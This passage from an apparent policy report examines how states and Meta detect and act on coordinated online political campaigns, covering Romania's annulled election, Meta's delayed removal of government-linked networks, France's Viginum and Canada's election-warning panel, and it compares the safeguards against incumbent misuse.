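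Critics also object that politicians choose the judges. Romania's president and each chamber of parliament appoint three of the nine. This is a reason for caution but not proof of bias, since many constitutional courts have political appointees. The judges were unanimous in annulling the election, and they had let the result stand on 2 December.

A more specific concern is that the president controlled the evidence, since the public saw only the notes his office released. A public warning before the first round would have left the decision to voters. Canada has a formal threshold for issuing such warnings.

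### What has come out since

In February 2026, Republican staff in the US Congress added to the doubts by publishing the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), which drew on TikTok's internal documents. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, TikTok had told Romania and the European Commission that it had neither found nor received "any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts" associated with Georgescu's campaign.

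TikTok had reason to stress that denial because it faced a possible fine, and the committee did because it was building a case that European regulators censor speech. President Dan replied that the report only partly reflected one private company's answer (Năstase, 2026, *Romania is not subject of Preliminary Report of Judiciary Committee*). That is reasonable, but Romania could answer the denial more effectively by publishing a method or a sample of the 25,000 accounts.

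Officials repeated their conclusion in December 2025, after members of parliament discussed the defence council's report on 2024. The committee chair, Mihai Weber, said that "state and non-state actors" had interfered in favour of a candidate, according to *Parliament/CSAT 2024 activity report analysed in defence committees* (Năstase, 2025). The members had received answers based only on unclassified information.

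The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited "serious indications" of foreign interference. The legal question is the narrower one of whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced risks to the election, as the Digital Services Act requires.

In October 2026 the commission was still collecting evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The following month the commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommendation feed, but the finding concerned a "rabbit hole" effect on users (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026), not Romania's election.

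Georgescu is also on trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 other defendants, in a case that opened in Bucharest on 9 September 2026. Prosecutors say that Georgescu and Potra discussed a plan to turn protests violent after the annulment, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026). Because the alleged plot came after the annulled vote, a conviction would not settle the dispute over TikTok.

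### Who gained from the annulment

Romania meets the highest grade of evidence used for the other countries, which is documented action against an electoral opponent. State agencies monitored a campaign, reported it as coordinated, and supplied the evidence a court relied on when it annulled the election after an outsider had won the first round. People made every important decision, and the published record does not show that AI identified the accounts.

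The annulment benefited those in office, but that does not by itself show they acted in bad faith. It extended Iohannis's term and let the governing parties compete again for an office they had been about to lose. However, the campaign's finances gave the authorities a real reason to act, and the governing parties lost the rerun.

Opposition to the ruling also went well beyond Georgescu's supporters. Lasconi, who might have beaten him two days later, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". On the second anniversary of the decision, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, told Novacovici (2026) that the annulment was a black stain on the court's history (*Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*).

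## Meta: networks run by governments and ruling parties

In Romania, state agencies accused an outsider's supporters of running a coordinated campaign. State agencies have little reason to look for a network that belongs to the government, so the platform hosting the accounts is often left to detect it. Meta, called Facebook until 2021, has removed networks tied to armies, ministries and ruling parties. It has also left some running for about a year after its staff found them.

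### What the rule forbids

Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour targets deception, whatever the accounts post and whichever side they support. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what these campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable if real supporters posted it. Ana and her fellow volunteers posted as themselves, so the rule would not cover them, but it would cover a ministry employee who invented thirty voters to post the same message.

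Gleicher singled out foreign networks and networks that a government runs to target its own citizens as especially serious. For both, Facebook promised to remove everything on the platform connected to the operation and the people behind it, and to announce the removal when it happened.

The current rule, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, is weaker. It still lists foreign interference as a separate offence but no longer lists government interference, as earlier versions did, although a government's fake network still breaks the general ban. Meta now removes the accounts and pages "directly involved" and shares its findings "whenever possible". Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company was simplifying the policy and wanted to spare genuine groups that a covert network had infiltrated. That is a sensible aim, but it did not require dropping the government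 category.

### From a suspicious cluster to a removal

Internal files from 2019 and 2020 show how a case moved through the company. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, gave them to a group of Indian news organisations, and The Caravan's *How Facebook delayed action on inauthentic accounts benefitting BJP MP Vinod Sonkar* (2022) describes them in detail:

1. Zhang found a cluster of suspicious accounts and logged it in the company's task system.
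2. An investigator checked whether the accounts were fake or hijacked.
3. Operations staff chose a penalty. A common one was the identity checkpoint, which locks an account until its owner proves who they are.
4. A manager applied the penalty. If an account belonged to someone prominent, a system called cross-check flagged it for extra review.
5. In politically sensitive cases, the public policy staff for that country were consulted and could approve the action.

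Zhang redacted her methods, so it isn't clear how much of the search was automated. She told ThePrint that warning signs include a very new account, a lack of friends and a computer-generated profile picture. Software produced the cross-check flag, but people made the other decisions. Any of those people could delay a removal by asking for another opinion or not replying.

### Honduras and Azerbaijan

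Facebook hired Zhang in January 2018 to work on fake likes, comments and shares, most of which had nothing to do with politics. She looked for political networks in her spare time. About six months into the job, she found that most of the likes on posts by Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, were fake.

The likes came from Facebook Pages that used the names and photographs of ordinary people, although Pages are meant for businesses, organisations and public figures. Facebook allows each user only one personal account, but a user could create many such Pages, as SiliconANGLE (2021) explains.

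The evidence about who was responsible was unusually good. According to Whistleblower Network News, one person administered hundreds of the fake Pages as well as Hernández's official Page. Facebook could see this because it knew who controlled each Page, which outside researchers usually can't find out.

Even so, Facebook did not announce a removal until July 2019. Zhang told Time that it took her almost a year to get the operation taken down and that the accounts "came back right afterwards". The Guardian's explanation, quoted by Hasnain in *How Facebook let fake engagement distort global politics*, is that her colleagues agreed the abuse was bad but had few resources. Honduras had only 4.5 million Facebook users, and nobody outside the company was pressing for action.

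In August 2019 Zhang found the same tactic in Azerbaijan, where a network that appeared to be linked to the ruling party used Pages disguised as citizens. The Pages praised the president and posted to intimidate dissidents and independent news outlets. The Caravan reports that it took Zhang more than a year to get a systematic response to the two networks, and that she got it only by raising them on internal message boards and at company events. The delay was probably more harmful in Azerbaijan, because fake citizens can frighten real ones into silence, which is worse than exaggerating a president's popularity with fake likes.

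### The member of parliament's account

India was far more important to Facebook than either country. In December 2019 Zhang reported four networks there:

| Whom the network boosted | Accounts | Facebook's response that month |
|---|---|---|
| Congress leaders in Punjab | 526 | Identity checkpoint |
| Other Congress leaders | 51 | Identity checkpoint |
| BJP leaders | 65 | Identity checkpoint |
| Vinod Sonkar, a BJP member of parliament | about 50 | None |

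Staff had agreed on a checkpoint for all four networks. On 19 December a manager applied it to the first three, and Zhang pointed out that he had missed Sonkar's. The next day the manager was about to apply it there too when he noticed that cross-check had tagged one of the accounts as a "Government partner" and "High Priority Indian". He asked whether colleagues were comfortable going ahead. Zhang realised that the account was Sonkar's own, which meant that Sonkar, or someone with access to his account, was probably involved.

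Zhang suggested leaving the real account alone and locking only the fake ones. On 6 January 2020 an investigator questioned whether the accounts were doing anything deceptive, then agreed that they should go through the checkpoint. A day later another investigator wrote that there seemed to be no politically motivated coordinated inauthentic behaviour and that the colleague could close the task. Zhang says her manager's boss told her on 8 January to stop working on political networks altogether. She asked for action against Sonkar's network five times in all and did not get it.

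Facebook handled other Indian cases faster. On 7 February, the day before Delhi's state election, an investigator reported that another batch of fake accounts seemed to be linked to people who ran the Pages of three Congress politicians in Punjab. Shivnath Thukral, then Facebook's public policy director for India and South Asia, approved action within about eight hours.

Zhang concluded that Facebook was comfortable removing other parties' networks but hesitated over the BJP's. Four networks are too few to prove that, and one of the three that Facebook acted against in December supported BJP leaders. The Delhi election also made the February case more urgent. But the files show that an approved removal stopped when a governing party politician's account was found in the network, while another removal went ahead despite a similar link to Congress politicians.

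Facebook had some ordinary reasons for the delay, since Sonkar's network was small and the investigators were busy with unrest over India's new citizenship law. These could explain a wait of a few weeks, but locking fifty accounts takes little work once an investigator has checked them.

Facebook fired Zhang in the autumn of 2020. On her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo about what she had found, according to *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021). The company told the Guardian in 2021 that it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities, and that it had taken down more than 100 networks, about half of them domestic. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook ignored the problem, but it doesn't explain why the company took so long to act on particular networks.

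### Whom Facebook chose to name

Facebook can also favour an incumbent in how it announces a removal. In April 2019, shortly before India's general election, it removed 687 Pages and accounts that it linked to people in an "IT cell", or online campaign team, of the opposition Congress party. In announcing the removal of a second network, it named only an Indian technology company, Silver Touch. A news agency report carried by NewsClick accused Facebook of quietly leaving out the ruling BJP.

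The second network included The India Eye, a page with more than 2 million followers that supported Modi and attacked the Congress leader. According to DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*, Silver Touch had reportedly also built Modi's official app. The company's managers denied any connection with the page.

Facebook may have reported only what it could prove, since evidence about a contractor's staff doesn't show who paid the contractor. But voters still read about cheating by one party and misconduct by a technology company few of them had heard of.

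### An army unit and an election ban

In September 2023 the Washington Post reported that Facebook had left up fake accounts run by an Indian army unit in Kashmir for about a year after its investigators found them. The accounts praised the army and attacked Kashmiri journalists. Executives in the Delhi office objected to removing them because they did not want to antagonise the government and worried that they could go to prison. More senior executives eventually ordered the removal.

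Facebook acted much faster in Uganda. Days before the presidential election of January 2021, it removed a network that it linked to the government's information ministry. The accounts had promoted President Yoweri Museveni, who was standing for re-election. Museveni's government blocked Facebook before the vote, saying the company had taken sides.

After Facebook enforced its rule in Uganda, the government blocked the platform. The block also hurt the opposition, whose supporters could no longer use Facebook to campaign in the last days before the election unless they found a way around it. A platform that wants to protect voters therefore faces a dilemma when a government might retaliate, and some people who argue for delaying enforcement may do so in good faith.

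### How pressure reaches a removal

India could do far more damage to Meta than Uganda could. By the time of The Caravan's article, Facebook had more than 300 million users there and WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, had more than 400 million. In April 2020, a few months after the Sonkar case stalled, Facebook announced a $5.7 billion investment in Jio Platforms, an Indian technology company.

The party's own advertising mattered much less. The BJP was Facebook's biggest political advertiser in India, but it spent only 46 million rupees, roughly $600,000, between February 2019 and August 2020. That is less than 1% of what Facebook India earned from advertising in a single year. Losing access to India would have hurt Facebook far more than losing the BJP as a customer, and executives may consider that risk even when a government has not threatened to block the platform.

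Employees in India face a more personal risk, because Indian police can arrest an executive in Delhi more easily than an investigator in California. Managers have good reason to listen when local staff say a decision could endanger them. A government can therefore influence a removal even if it never learns that Facebook is considering one.

The policy team adds to the problem because its members need good relations with ministers and also advise on enforcing rules against ministers' allies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Ankhi Das, who then led policy for Facebook in India, had opposed applying the hate speech rules to a BJP politician. She reportedly argued that doing so would "damage the company's business prospects in the country", as quoted by The Caravan. Das may have believed this was sound advice, since protecting the business was part of her job.

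This can happen without any change to the detection software. An auditor who tested Facebook's tools for political bias might have found none, because staff found Sonkar's network as readily as the Congress ones. If there was bias, it entered between detection and removal. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare how long each removal was delayed and who had asked for the delay.

This kind of capture is hard to prove because the incumbent benefits from inaction. The files are good evidence of delay, but they contain no order to protect the BJP.

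### Fewer reports, and a gap in one of them

Meta published reports on these networks almost every month in 2021, then quarterly from 2022. It lists three for 2025, in February, May and December, with nearly seven months between the last two. That December, it switched to two a year, and it published the 2026 reports in March and August. The reports now also cover scams, drug cartels, terrorism and commercial spyware.

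Domestic networks still appear in them. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes one that operated in Romania and targeted Romanians, which Meta removed before it gained a real audience. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) and Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) cover four more:

| Country | Accounts, Pages and Groups removed | Whom Meta linked to the network | Whom it supported |
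|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | 32 | People associated with the regional government of Gagauzia | The Heart of Moldova party |
| Poland | 115 | One person in Poland | The opposition Law and Justice party |
| India | 222 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pakistan | 45 | The military's public relations wing | The central government |

The Pakistani case shows that Meta is still willing to accuse a powerful state institution of deceiving its own public. The network's fake journalists and activists claimed to come from Balochistan, a province with an armed separatist movement, and spread messages of national unity. The operators used AI to write posts in English and Urdu and to make realistic videos of invented journalists. Meta began investigating after another company in the industry shared information.

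Meta's description of the Indian network is much less informative, although the network was the largest of the four. Meta explains how the operators used AI and what hobbies their fake people discussed, but not who the operators were or which party or policy they promoted. Meta may have been unable to identify the operators, but it could still have described their political posts, as it did for Poland. Given the history in India, the omission invites suspicion, which Meta could easily have dispelled.

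Most cases in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, come from Russia and Iran. The report attributes no network to a government targeting its own citizens. That could mean that governments have become more careful or moved to other platforms, or that Meta is looking elsewhere.

Some governments and ruling parties may also be hiring outsiders. The August report describes an operation in Israel that posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon, among other countries, probably for several paying clients. Meta does not name them. In Honduras, an Israeli firm ran Facebook ads that supported Hernández and attacked his opponents, and Time reported that nobody knew who had paid for them.

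### What outsiders can check

Meta places public content from the networks it removes in its Influence Operations Research Archive, which is open to researchers it has vetted. It also posts technical clues, such as the web addresses a network used, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can use this material to test whether the accounts in a published case worked together and to look for the same operators on other platforms.

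But the archive contains only the networks that Meta decided to remove. Sonkar's would not have been there in 2020, and neither would the Indian army's during the year it stayed online. To find live networks, researchers have to search public posts themselves. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists and academics used for this, and its replacement, the Content Library, is open only to approved researchers. Neither tool shows who controls an account, which was the decisive evidence in Honduras.

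Meta could publish the date an employee first reported each network and the date the company removed it. This would make delays visible without exposing its detection methods. For Honduras, the dates would have been about a year apart.

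## France and Canada: limits on who may detect and who may announce

France restricts what its service for detecting election interference may look for, but lets politicians decide which findings to publish. In Canada, five senior civil servants, rather than politicians, decide whether to issue a formal warning about interference during a campaign.

### France's four conditions

France created Viginum, its service for detecting foreign digital interference, in July 2021. The decision followed the murder of the schoolteacher Samuel Paty, after which foreign accounts spread the claim that France was Islamophobic. Viginum belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the Prime Minister.

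The founding decree defines foreign digital interference by four conditions, and an operation must meet all of them:

- It spreads factual claims that are manifestly false or misleading.
- It spreads them deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means, such as fake accounts.
- A foreign state or other foreign body is involved, directly or indirectly.
- The claims could harm the nation's fundamental interests.

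Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, explained how the service applies these conditions in a Recorded Future News interview, *Focus on Elon Musk’s algorithms, not his words, says France’s disinformation agency*. Viginum focuses more on fake accounts and other artificial methods than on whether a story is true, because "We are not the Ministry of Truth". It also does not deal with domestic actors, so Ana and her thirty fellow volunteers would be outside its remit even if the housing ministry proved their message false.

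A second decree, from December 2021, governs personal data. It lets Viginum automatically collect public posts from large platforms, but only to detect and describe foreign digital interference, and the service must delete the data within four months. A minister could not lawfully ask Viginum for a list of people complaining about housing. Britain's unit, by contrast, is not limited to foreign actors.

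Software does part of the detection. Viginum has published the code of D3lta, which finds text copied on a large scale, and helped build another tool that runs ten detectors of AI-generated content at once. D3lta would also match the volunteers' copies of Ana's message, so an analyst has to work out whether anyone foreign is involved.

### When foreign accounts support a real party

Suppose a foreign network copies Ana's message onto 10,000 fake accounts. If the ministry did bury its waiting-list figures, the message is true and the operation does not meet the first condition, however many accounts it uses. If the message is false, Viginum can investigate. Its analysts will probably collect Ana's post along with the copies, because they have to look at both foreign and domestic accounts to tell them apart.

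Even if Viginum handled all of this properly, the government could still hurt Ana's party by truthfully announcing that foreign accounts were spreading the story about the waiting list. Many voters would conclude that the story came from abroad. The foreign-actor rule keeps Ana from being investigated, but it doesn't limit how politicians describe the result.

The rule does seem to restrain Viginum when foreigners support a party openly. Elon Musk, who owns X, backed the far-right AfD before Germany's 2025 election. Dhiver said Musk was free to comment as a citizen, and that the question for regulators was whether X had manipulated its algorithm to promote or hide content. Viginum gives Arcom, the French media regulator, technical help on such questions.

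### Who decides to publish

Viginum investigates but does not decide whether to tell the public. "It's always a political decision," Dhiver said. In February 2024, for example, France joined Germany and Poland in exposing Portal Kombat, a network of nearly 200 pro-Russian news sites. Dhiver said the interior ministry had made that decision.

Governments have good reason to weigh the consequences before announcing an operation, because most operations reach few people and an official announcement can give them a much larger audience. Viginum therefore assesses the short-term risk before politicians decide, though Dhiver said nobody has found a reliable way to measure long-term effects. This uncertainty also makes favouritism hard to prove. A minister can justify exposing an operation against an ally by saying it was dangerous, and justify keeping quiet about one against a rival by saying publicity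 would have helped the attackers.

An ethics and scientific committee follows Viginum's work. Its chair comes from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and its other members include a representative of Arcom. In October 2026 Arcom chose Catherine Jentile, a former television journalist, to replace Benoît Loutrel in that seat (Paquette, 2026, *Catherine Jentile va intégrer le comité d’éthique et scientifique de Viginum*). Having outside bodies choose members makes it harder for a Prime Minister to fill the committee with allies. But the committee can only make recommendations and report each year, and it cannot stop an operation or force the government to publish a finding.

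### The 2026 municipal elections

Viginum detected four foreign operations during the campaign for the March 2026 municipal elections, according to an interview with Dhiver by the French research institute IRIS (2026). Two came from known pro-Russian groups, Storm-1516 and Matriochka, and two from emerging ones.

Viginum described one operation, Rokh Solis, in a separate report. The operation used a fake radical Islamist group to try to polarise public debate by exploiting Muslims in France. Linked accounts promoted actions on the streets of Paris and posters in Marseille. Despite many attempts to amplify the material artificially, few people saw it online before the elections.

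Rokh Solis shows why a state might want a service like Viginum. Voters who believed the group was real might have turned against their Muslim neighbours or against candidates who sought Muslims' votes. The case also shows how little we learn from counting operations, because one that hardly anyone saw counts as much as one that reached millions.

### Preparing for the 2027 presidential election

Viginum's operating budget has since risen from €2.5 million in 2025 to €3.6 million in 2026, with 61 posts, according to *Ingérences étrangères* (Paquette, 2026). The service also obtained six more posts and another €1 million, mostly for training and public education, with some for AI detection tools. Its director, Marc-Antoine Brillant, had told parliament that the service did not necessarily need many more resources and that growth could make it rigid.

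Viginum has also begun to build contacts with all the political parties. On 11 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu met several of them to discuss the interference that officials had identified (CNEWS's *«Identifier les risques»* (2026)). Afterwards he warned of "heavy threats" to the presidential election and outlined some ideas for countering them (franceinfo's *Sébastien Lecornu évoque des "menaces lourdes" d'ingérences sur la présidentielle* (2026)). Briefing the opposition is a useful check, because a party that has heard the evidence can object if a minister later exaggerates it, but here it was the head of the government who called the meeting.

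By 20 October Viginum had identified about a hundred foreign disinformation operations aimed at the presidential election, according to Public Sénat's *Protéger face aux ingérences numériques étrangères* (2026). The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, also gave that figure publicly (David, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*, 2026). The total could alarm voters, but they can't learn from it which candidates the operations attacked or helped, or how many people saw them.

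An accurate warning can favour one side, depending on who was targeted. Laborde (2026), in *Can Russian Meddling Swing France's Presidential Election?*, reports that Russian-linked campaigns have targeted three of the most pro-Ukrainian candidates. President Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again, but his government has strongly supported Ukraine, so exposing those campaigns could help candidates close to the government. This is a reason to have someone other than ministers decide when to announce the campaigns and what to say about them, but not a reason to hide them.

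### A bill without the foreign condition

On 22 July 2026 the French government introduced a bill "on combating foreign interference in democratic life", set out in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026). The bill leaves Viginum's remit unchanged, but its main measures do not depend on foreign involvement.

A 2018 law lets a judge order platforms to stop the spread of false claims in the months before a national election. The bill would extend this to all elections. It would also create a similar procedure, available at any time, for false claims that threaten serious and imminent harm to certain national interests, including the regular functioning of institutions. Both procedures apply only to claims that are manifestly false or misleading and that someone is spreading deliberately, massively, and by artificial or automated means. These conditions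 are close to Viginum's, except that they don't require foreign involvement.

Acting as the government's legal adviser, the Conseil d’Etat pointed out in *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026) that the bill covered more than foreign interference, and suggested a more accurate title. It also noted that the government had cited risks from domestic disinformation without describing any examples. The government kept the original title.

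The bill still has much stronger protections than India's Sahyog portal. A judge decides, platforms can appeal, and people whose posts are affected can ask the judge to change or withdraw the order. Opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations are exempt. Candidates and parties, not only the government, can use the election procedure.

An early case under the 2018 law targeted a minister. In 2019 two Communist politicians asked a Paris court to order the removal of a tweet in which Christophe Castaner, then interior minister, said protesters had attacked a hospital. People had entered the hospital grounds, but the evidence did not support his claim of an attack. The court refused because the tweet exaggerated something that had happened. The same reasoning would protect Ana if she called the ministry's figures "buried" when the ministry had published them late.

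The Conseil d'État approved the new procedure but doubted that it would work well. Even a fast ruling could come after a false claim had spread, and the person asking for it might struggle to gather the evidence in time. The government's measure of success is also a problem. Its impact study lists an increase in court-ordered removals as the goal for the election procedure, even though removals ought to fall if foreign campaigns became less common.

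David reports that senators who examined the bill in October thought it did not go far enough. A separate Senate report had raised the idea of "domestic interference", which critics saw as a threat to ordinary opposition. Atlantico's *« Ingérences intérieures »* (2026) asks whether opposing a government now counts as destabilising it. The column is hostile to the report, but the question is fair. A rule limited to foreign actors gives officials a reason to stop when they find that an account belongs to a genuine French voter, and a category of domestic interference would remove that reason.

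The government has also announced a commission to inform the public about foreign interference during election periods. Depending on who sits on it, the commission could take some of the decisions about publication away from ministers. *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026), by the French government's planning body, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, also discusses the need for a transparent way to alert citizens. Canada has had a panel for warning the public since 2019.

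### Canada's panel of five

Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol applies during election campaigns, when the government is expected to limit itself to routine and urgent business. The main detection work falls to a task force known as SITE, which brings together the foreign ministry, the federal police and two intelligence agencies. It reports to a panel of five people:

- the Clerk of the Privy Council, who heads the civil service
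- the Prime Minister's national security and intelligence adviser
- the senior civil servants in charge of the justice, public safety and foreign affairs departments.

The panel must warn the public if it concludes, by consensus, that an incident or series of incidents threatens Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. Its members consider how badly the interference could affect the vote, whether it could damage the election's credibility, and how confident they are in the intelligence. The panel tells the Prime Minister, the other main party leaders and Elections Canada, which runs the vote, before it makes an announcement, but none of them can veto it.

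Unlike Viginum, the panel may consider domestic interference. The protocol focuses first on foreign interference but recognises that officials may not be able to establish who is responsible before polling day, and that foreign actors may work through Canadians. It also says officials will not use it to respond to ordinary democratic debate. This broader remit lets the panel act on a serious attack that nobody can attribute in time, but it makes the panel's restraint more important.

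Below the threshold, officials can brief the people affected. Each main party can name representatives to receive security clearance and classified briefings from SITE. A party can then protect its candidates without a public announcement that might help or hurt someone. But the representatives can't share what they learn with voters.

The panel isn't fully independent of the incumbent, because the Prime Minister chooses who holds all five jobs. Its members are career officials who expect to serve governments of different parties, which gives them a reason to appear neutral. An opposition leader might still prefer a panel that included a judge.

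### What the Hogue Commission found

The panel issued no warning in the 2019 or 2021 elections, both of which the governing Liberals won. News reports based on leaked intelligence later suggested that China had interfered in both, and the government appointed Marie-Josée Hogue, a judge, to lead a public inquiry. In her first report, in May 2024, Hogue found that foreign interference had occurred and might have affected the result in a small number of districts, but had not changed which party formed the government.

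In 2019, intelligence pointed to irregularities in the Liberal Party's contest to choose a candidate for Don Valley North, a Toronto district, including buses that carried international students to the vote. Officials briefed the party's security-cleared representatives during the campaign, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau learned of the allegations but kept the candidate. Hogue noted that the seat was considered safe for the Liberals, so interference in the party's contest could have affected who entered Parliament. The briefing system worked as designed, but it left the decision with the party that stood to lose a candidate, and voters knew nothing about the allegations.

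In 2021, false stories circulated in Chinese-language media about the Conservatives and Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of Parliament who had proposed a register of foreign agents. Chiu lost his seat in British Columbia. Hogue thought it reasonably possible that the stories had affected that result, but could not be certain. Officials had seen the stories but could not establish that the Chinese state was directing them.

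The Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, believed that interference had cost his party as many as nine seats. The Liberals won 160 seats to the Conservatives' 119, and would still have led by 151 to 128 if the Conservatives had taken all nine from them. O'Toole's estimate is therefore compatible with Hogue's finding about who formed the government, though losing those seats would have mattered a great deal to the candidates.

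The inquiry also heard about a false article on Trudeau published in 2019 by the *Buffalo Chronicle*, an American online publication. A government official asked Facebook to remove it, and Facebook did. Nobody made a similar request about the stories concerning Chiu. Officials explained that the Trudeau article could have affected the whole country, whereas the stories about Chiu stayed largely within one community. That distinction is reasonable, but a rule that gives priority to national effects will tend to favour party leaders over local candidates. In these two cases, it also meant that the incumbent received help and an opponent did not.

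### The 2025 campaign

Officials were more open in the 2025 election. SITE gave weekly public briefings, which let it disclose operations that did not reach the panel's threshold.

On 7 April SITE described an operation on the Chinese app WeChat about Mark Carney, who had replaced Trudeau as Prime Minister. SITE linked the account behind it to a Chinese Communist Party body and estimated that the posts had received between one and three million views. Some posts praised Carney's firmness towards the United States, and others attacked his experience. Because SITE described both kinds, his supporters could seek sympathy for him as a target of China, and his opponents could claim that China wanted him to win.

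Two weeks later, SITE disclosed an operation against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate and critic of the Chinese government. Accounts had circulated a mock "wanted" poster of him and material about a bounty Hong Kong police had placed on him, and Chinese platforms had restricted searches for his name. Tay was running in Don Valley North, the district involved in the 2019 allegations. He lost to the Liberal candidate a week after the announcement, but the result does not show what effect the operation had.

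The two disclosures are some evidence that the officials were not simply protecting the government, since one of the targets was an opponent. The panel again issued no formal warning, and the Liberals won.

### A warning that helps, or a silence that does

The main differences between the two systems are these:

| | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects | Viginum, under the Prime Minister's office | SITE, from four government bodies |
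| Domestic operations | Outside Viginum's remit | Possible, though foreign interference comes first |
| Who decides on a warning | Politicians | Five senior civil servants |
| Threshold for a warning | None in the founding decree | A threat to a free and fair election |
| Less serious findings | Politicians decide case by case | Private briefings, and public ones in 2025 |

France runs a greater risk than Canada of a warning that helps the incumbent. On the Thursday before a vote, a government could expose an operation that attacks its candidate, then wait until the following week to expose one that attacks a rival. Viginum's analysts would have followed every rule, and both announcements would be true. The opposition could complain about the timing only if it knew about the undisclosed operation.

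Canada's high threshold makes that less likely, but it increases the risk that officials will stay silent when silence helps the incumbent. A campaign that costs an opposition party a few seats may never threaten the election as a whole. Officials who are unsure will also find it safer to say nothing, because the public would see a mistaken warning immediately but might not learn of a mistaken silence for years, if ever. Canadians learned much of what happened in 2019 and 2021 only through leaks and a public inquiry.

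A wrong warning is usually harder to correct before polling day, so a high threshold makes sense for a formal announcement that the election is in danger. It makes less sense for that announcement to be the only way officials can inform voters. Regular briefings like those in 2025 let officials report a small operation as small, and a fixed weekly schedule makes it harder to time disclosures to suit the government.

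Either country could also publish a list of every operation after each election, giving the date officials detected it, whom it targeted, and when they told the parties and the public. Viginum already does part of this. It reported a total of 43 operations around the 2024 Paris Olympics. If a list for the 2027 election showed that the government had quickly exposed attacks on its allies and kept quiet about attacks on its rivals, voters would at least find out before the next election.

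## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards held

In nearly every case, software collected, matched or copied posts, and people made the decisions that hurt someone. The table's last column grades the evidence as high (action against an opposition party or its supporters), middle (monitoring or punishment of critics) or low (misuse possible but not shown).

| Case | Who defines the target | What software does | Who acts | Is the person told? | Who can appeal | Evidence of misuse |
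|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–24: reports to platforms | Researchers, election officials, White House staff | Searches posts and tracks reports | Platforms | Not about the report | Users who can show standing | Low for the 2020 reports, middle for the White House messages |
| Britain: counter-disinformation unit | Ministers choose the subjects | Collects and sorts public posts | Officials flag, platforms decide | No | Nobody, in practice | Middle |
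| India: Sahyog | Central and state officials | Sends notices; platforms' software removes posts and copies | Platforms, at legal risk | Sometimes, often without reasons | Users and platforms, but the main cases are on hold | High |
| United States, 2025–26: foreign students | Senior officials, using a private website's list | AI review announced, role unproven | State Department and ICE | On arrest or loss of a visa | Students and associations, in court | Middle |
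| United States, 2025–26: critics of ICE | ICE | Monitors public posts | ICE agents and prosecutors | Not about collection | Anyone who learns of a subpoena | Middle |
| Romania: annulled election | Intelligence services | None named | Constitutional Court | By the ruling itself | No domestic appeal | High |
| Meta: government networks | Meta | Marks prominent accounts for extra review | Meta staff | Account owners, once Meta acts | Nobody, if Meta does nothing | Low: delay is documented, the motive isn't |
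| France: Viginum | A government decree | Finds copied text and AI-generated content | Politicians decide what to publish | Only if politicians go public | An ethics committee can make recommendations | Low |
| Canada: panel of five | A written protocol | Unclear | Five senior civil servants | Parties, through briefings | Party leaders hear first but have no veto | Low |

Harm did not increase with the amount of software used in these cases. Romania's published notes name no detection tool, yet they helped to annul an election. France's service has published detection code, and nobody has shown that the service favoured an incumbent. In both the Indian and Romanian cases, a state agency chose the target and the action took effect before the people affected could respond. Officials could still have acted in good faith in both.

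### Four routes to misuse

One way monitoring becomes a tool for incumbents is through a definition that covers criticism of the office-holder. A definition fails if it would cover a true post attacking a minister. The Indian government's example of unlawful information, posts that show the nation in a poor state, fails this test, as does ICE's request for negative references to itself. France's decree passes because it covers only claims that are manifestly false or misleading.

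A system's purpose can also change after a government has bought or built it. Britain's unit moved from monitoring elections to monitoring a pandemic, a war and then riots, and its new platform can "pivot" to any priority. Ministers approve each new subject, including any that may be causing them political trouble.

Secrecy prevents appeals. Britain's unit won't say how many posts it has flagged, India doesn't publish its notices, and American subpoenas come with requests that companies keep quiet. A person who doesn't know that an official acted can't challenge the definition or the change of purpose either, so secrecy makes the other routes harder to close.

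The last route is pressure on a private intermediary. Under Indian law, a platform can lose its immunity, while White House staff hinted at changes to US law. Meta's staff in Delhi feared arrest. In the Kashmir case, the pressure kept deceptive accounts online, whereas the usual complaint is that such pressure censors speech.

Some cases differ from the others. The 2020 election reports worked mostly against the sitting president's side, even though his administration helped pass them on. The campaign against foreign students was hardly secret, since the White House announced it. In Canada, the main worry is that officials say too little. Punjab's governing party got journalists' pages taken down through copyright claims, without needing a monitoring system.

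### Courts and notice

A judge who reviews a removal request before anyone acts on it can prevent a bad removal, as happened under France's 2018 election law in the case of the interior minister's tweet about a hospital. Sahyog has no such review. Court review is a weak check, though, if the court hears only one side, as Romania's did when it opened and decided its case in a day.

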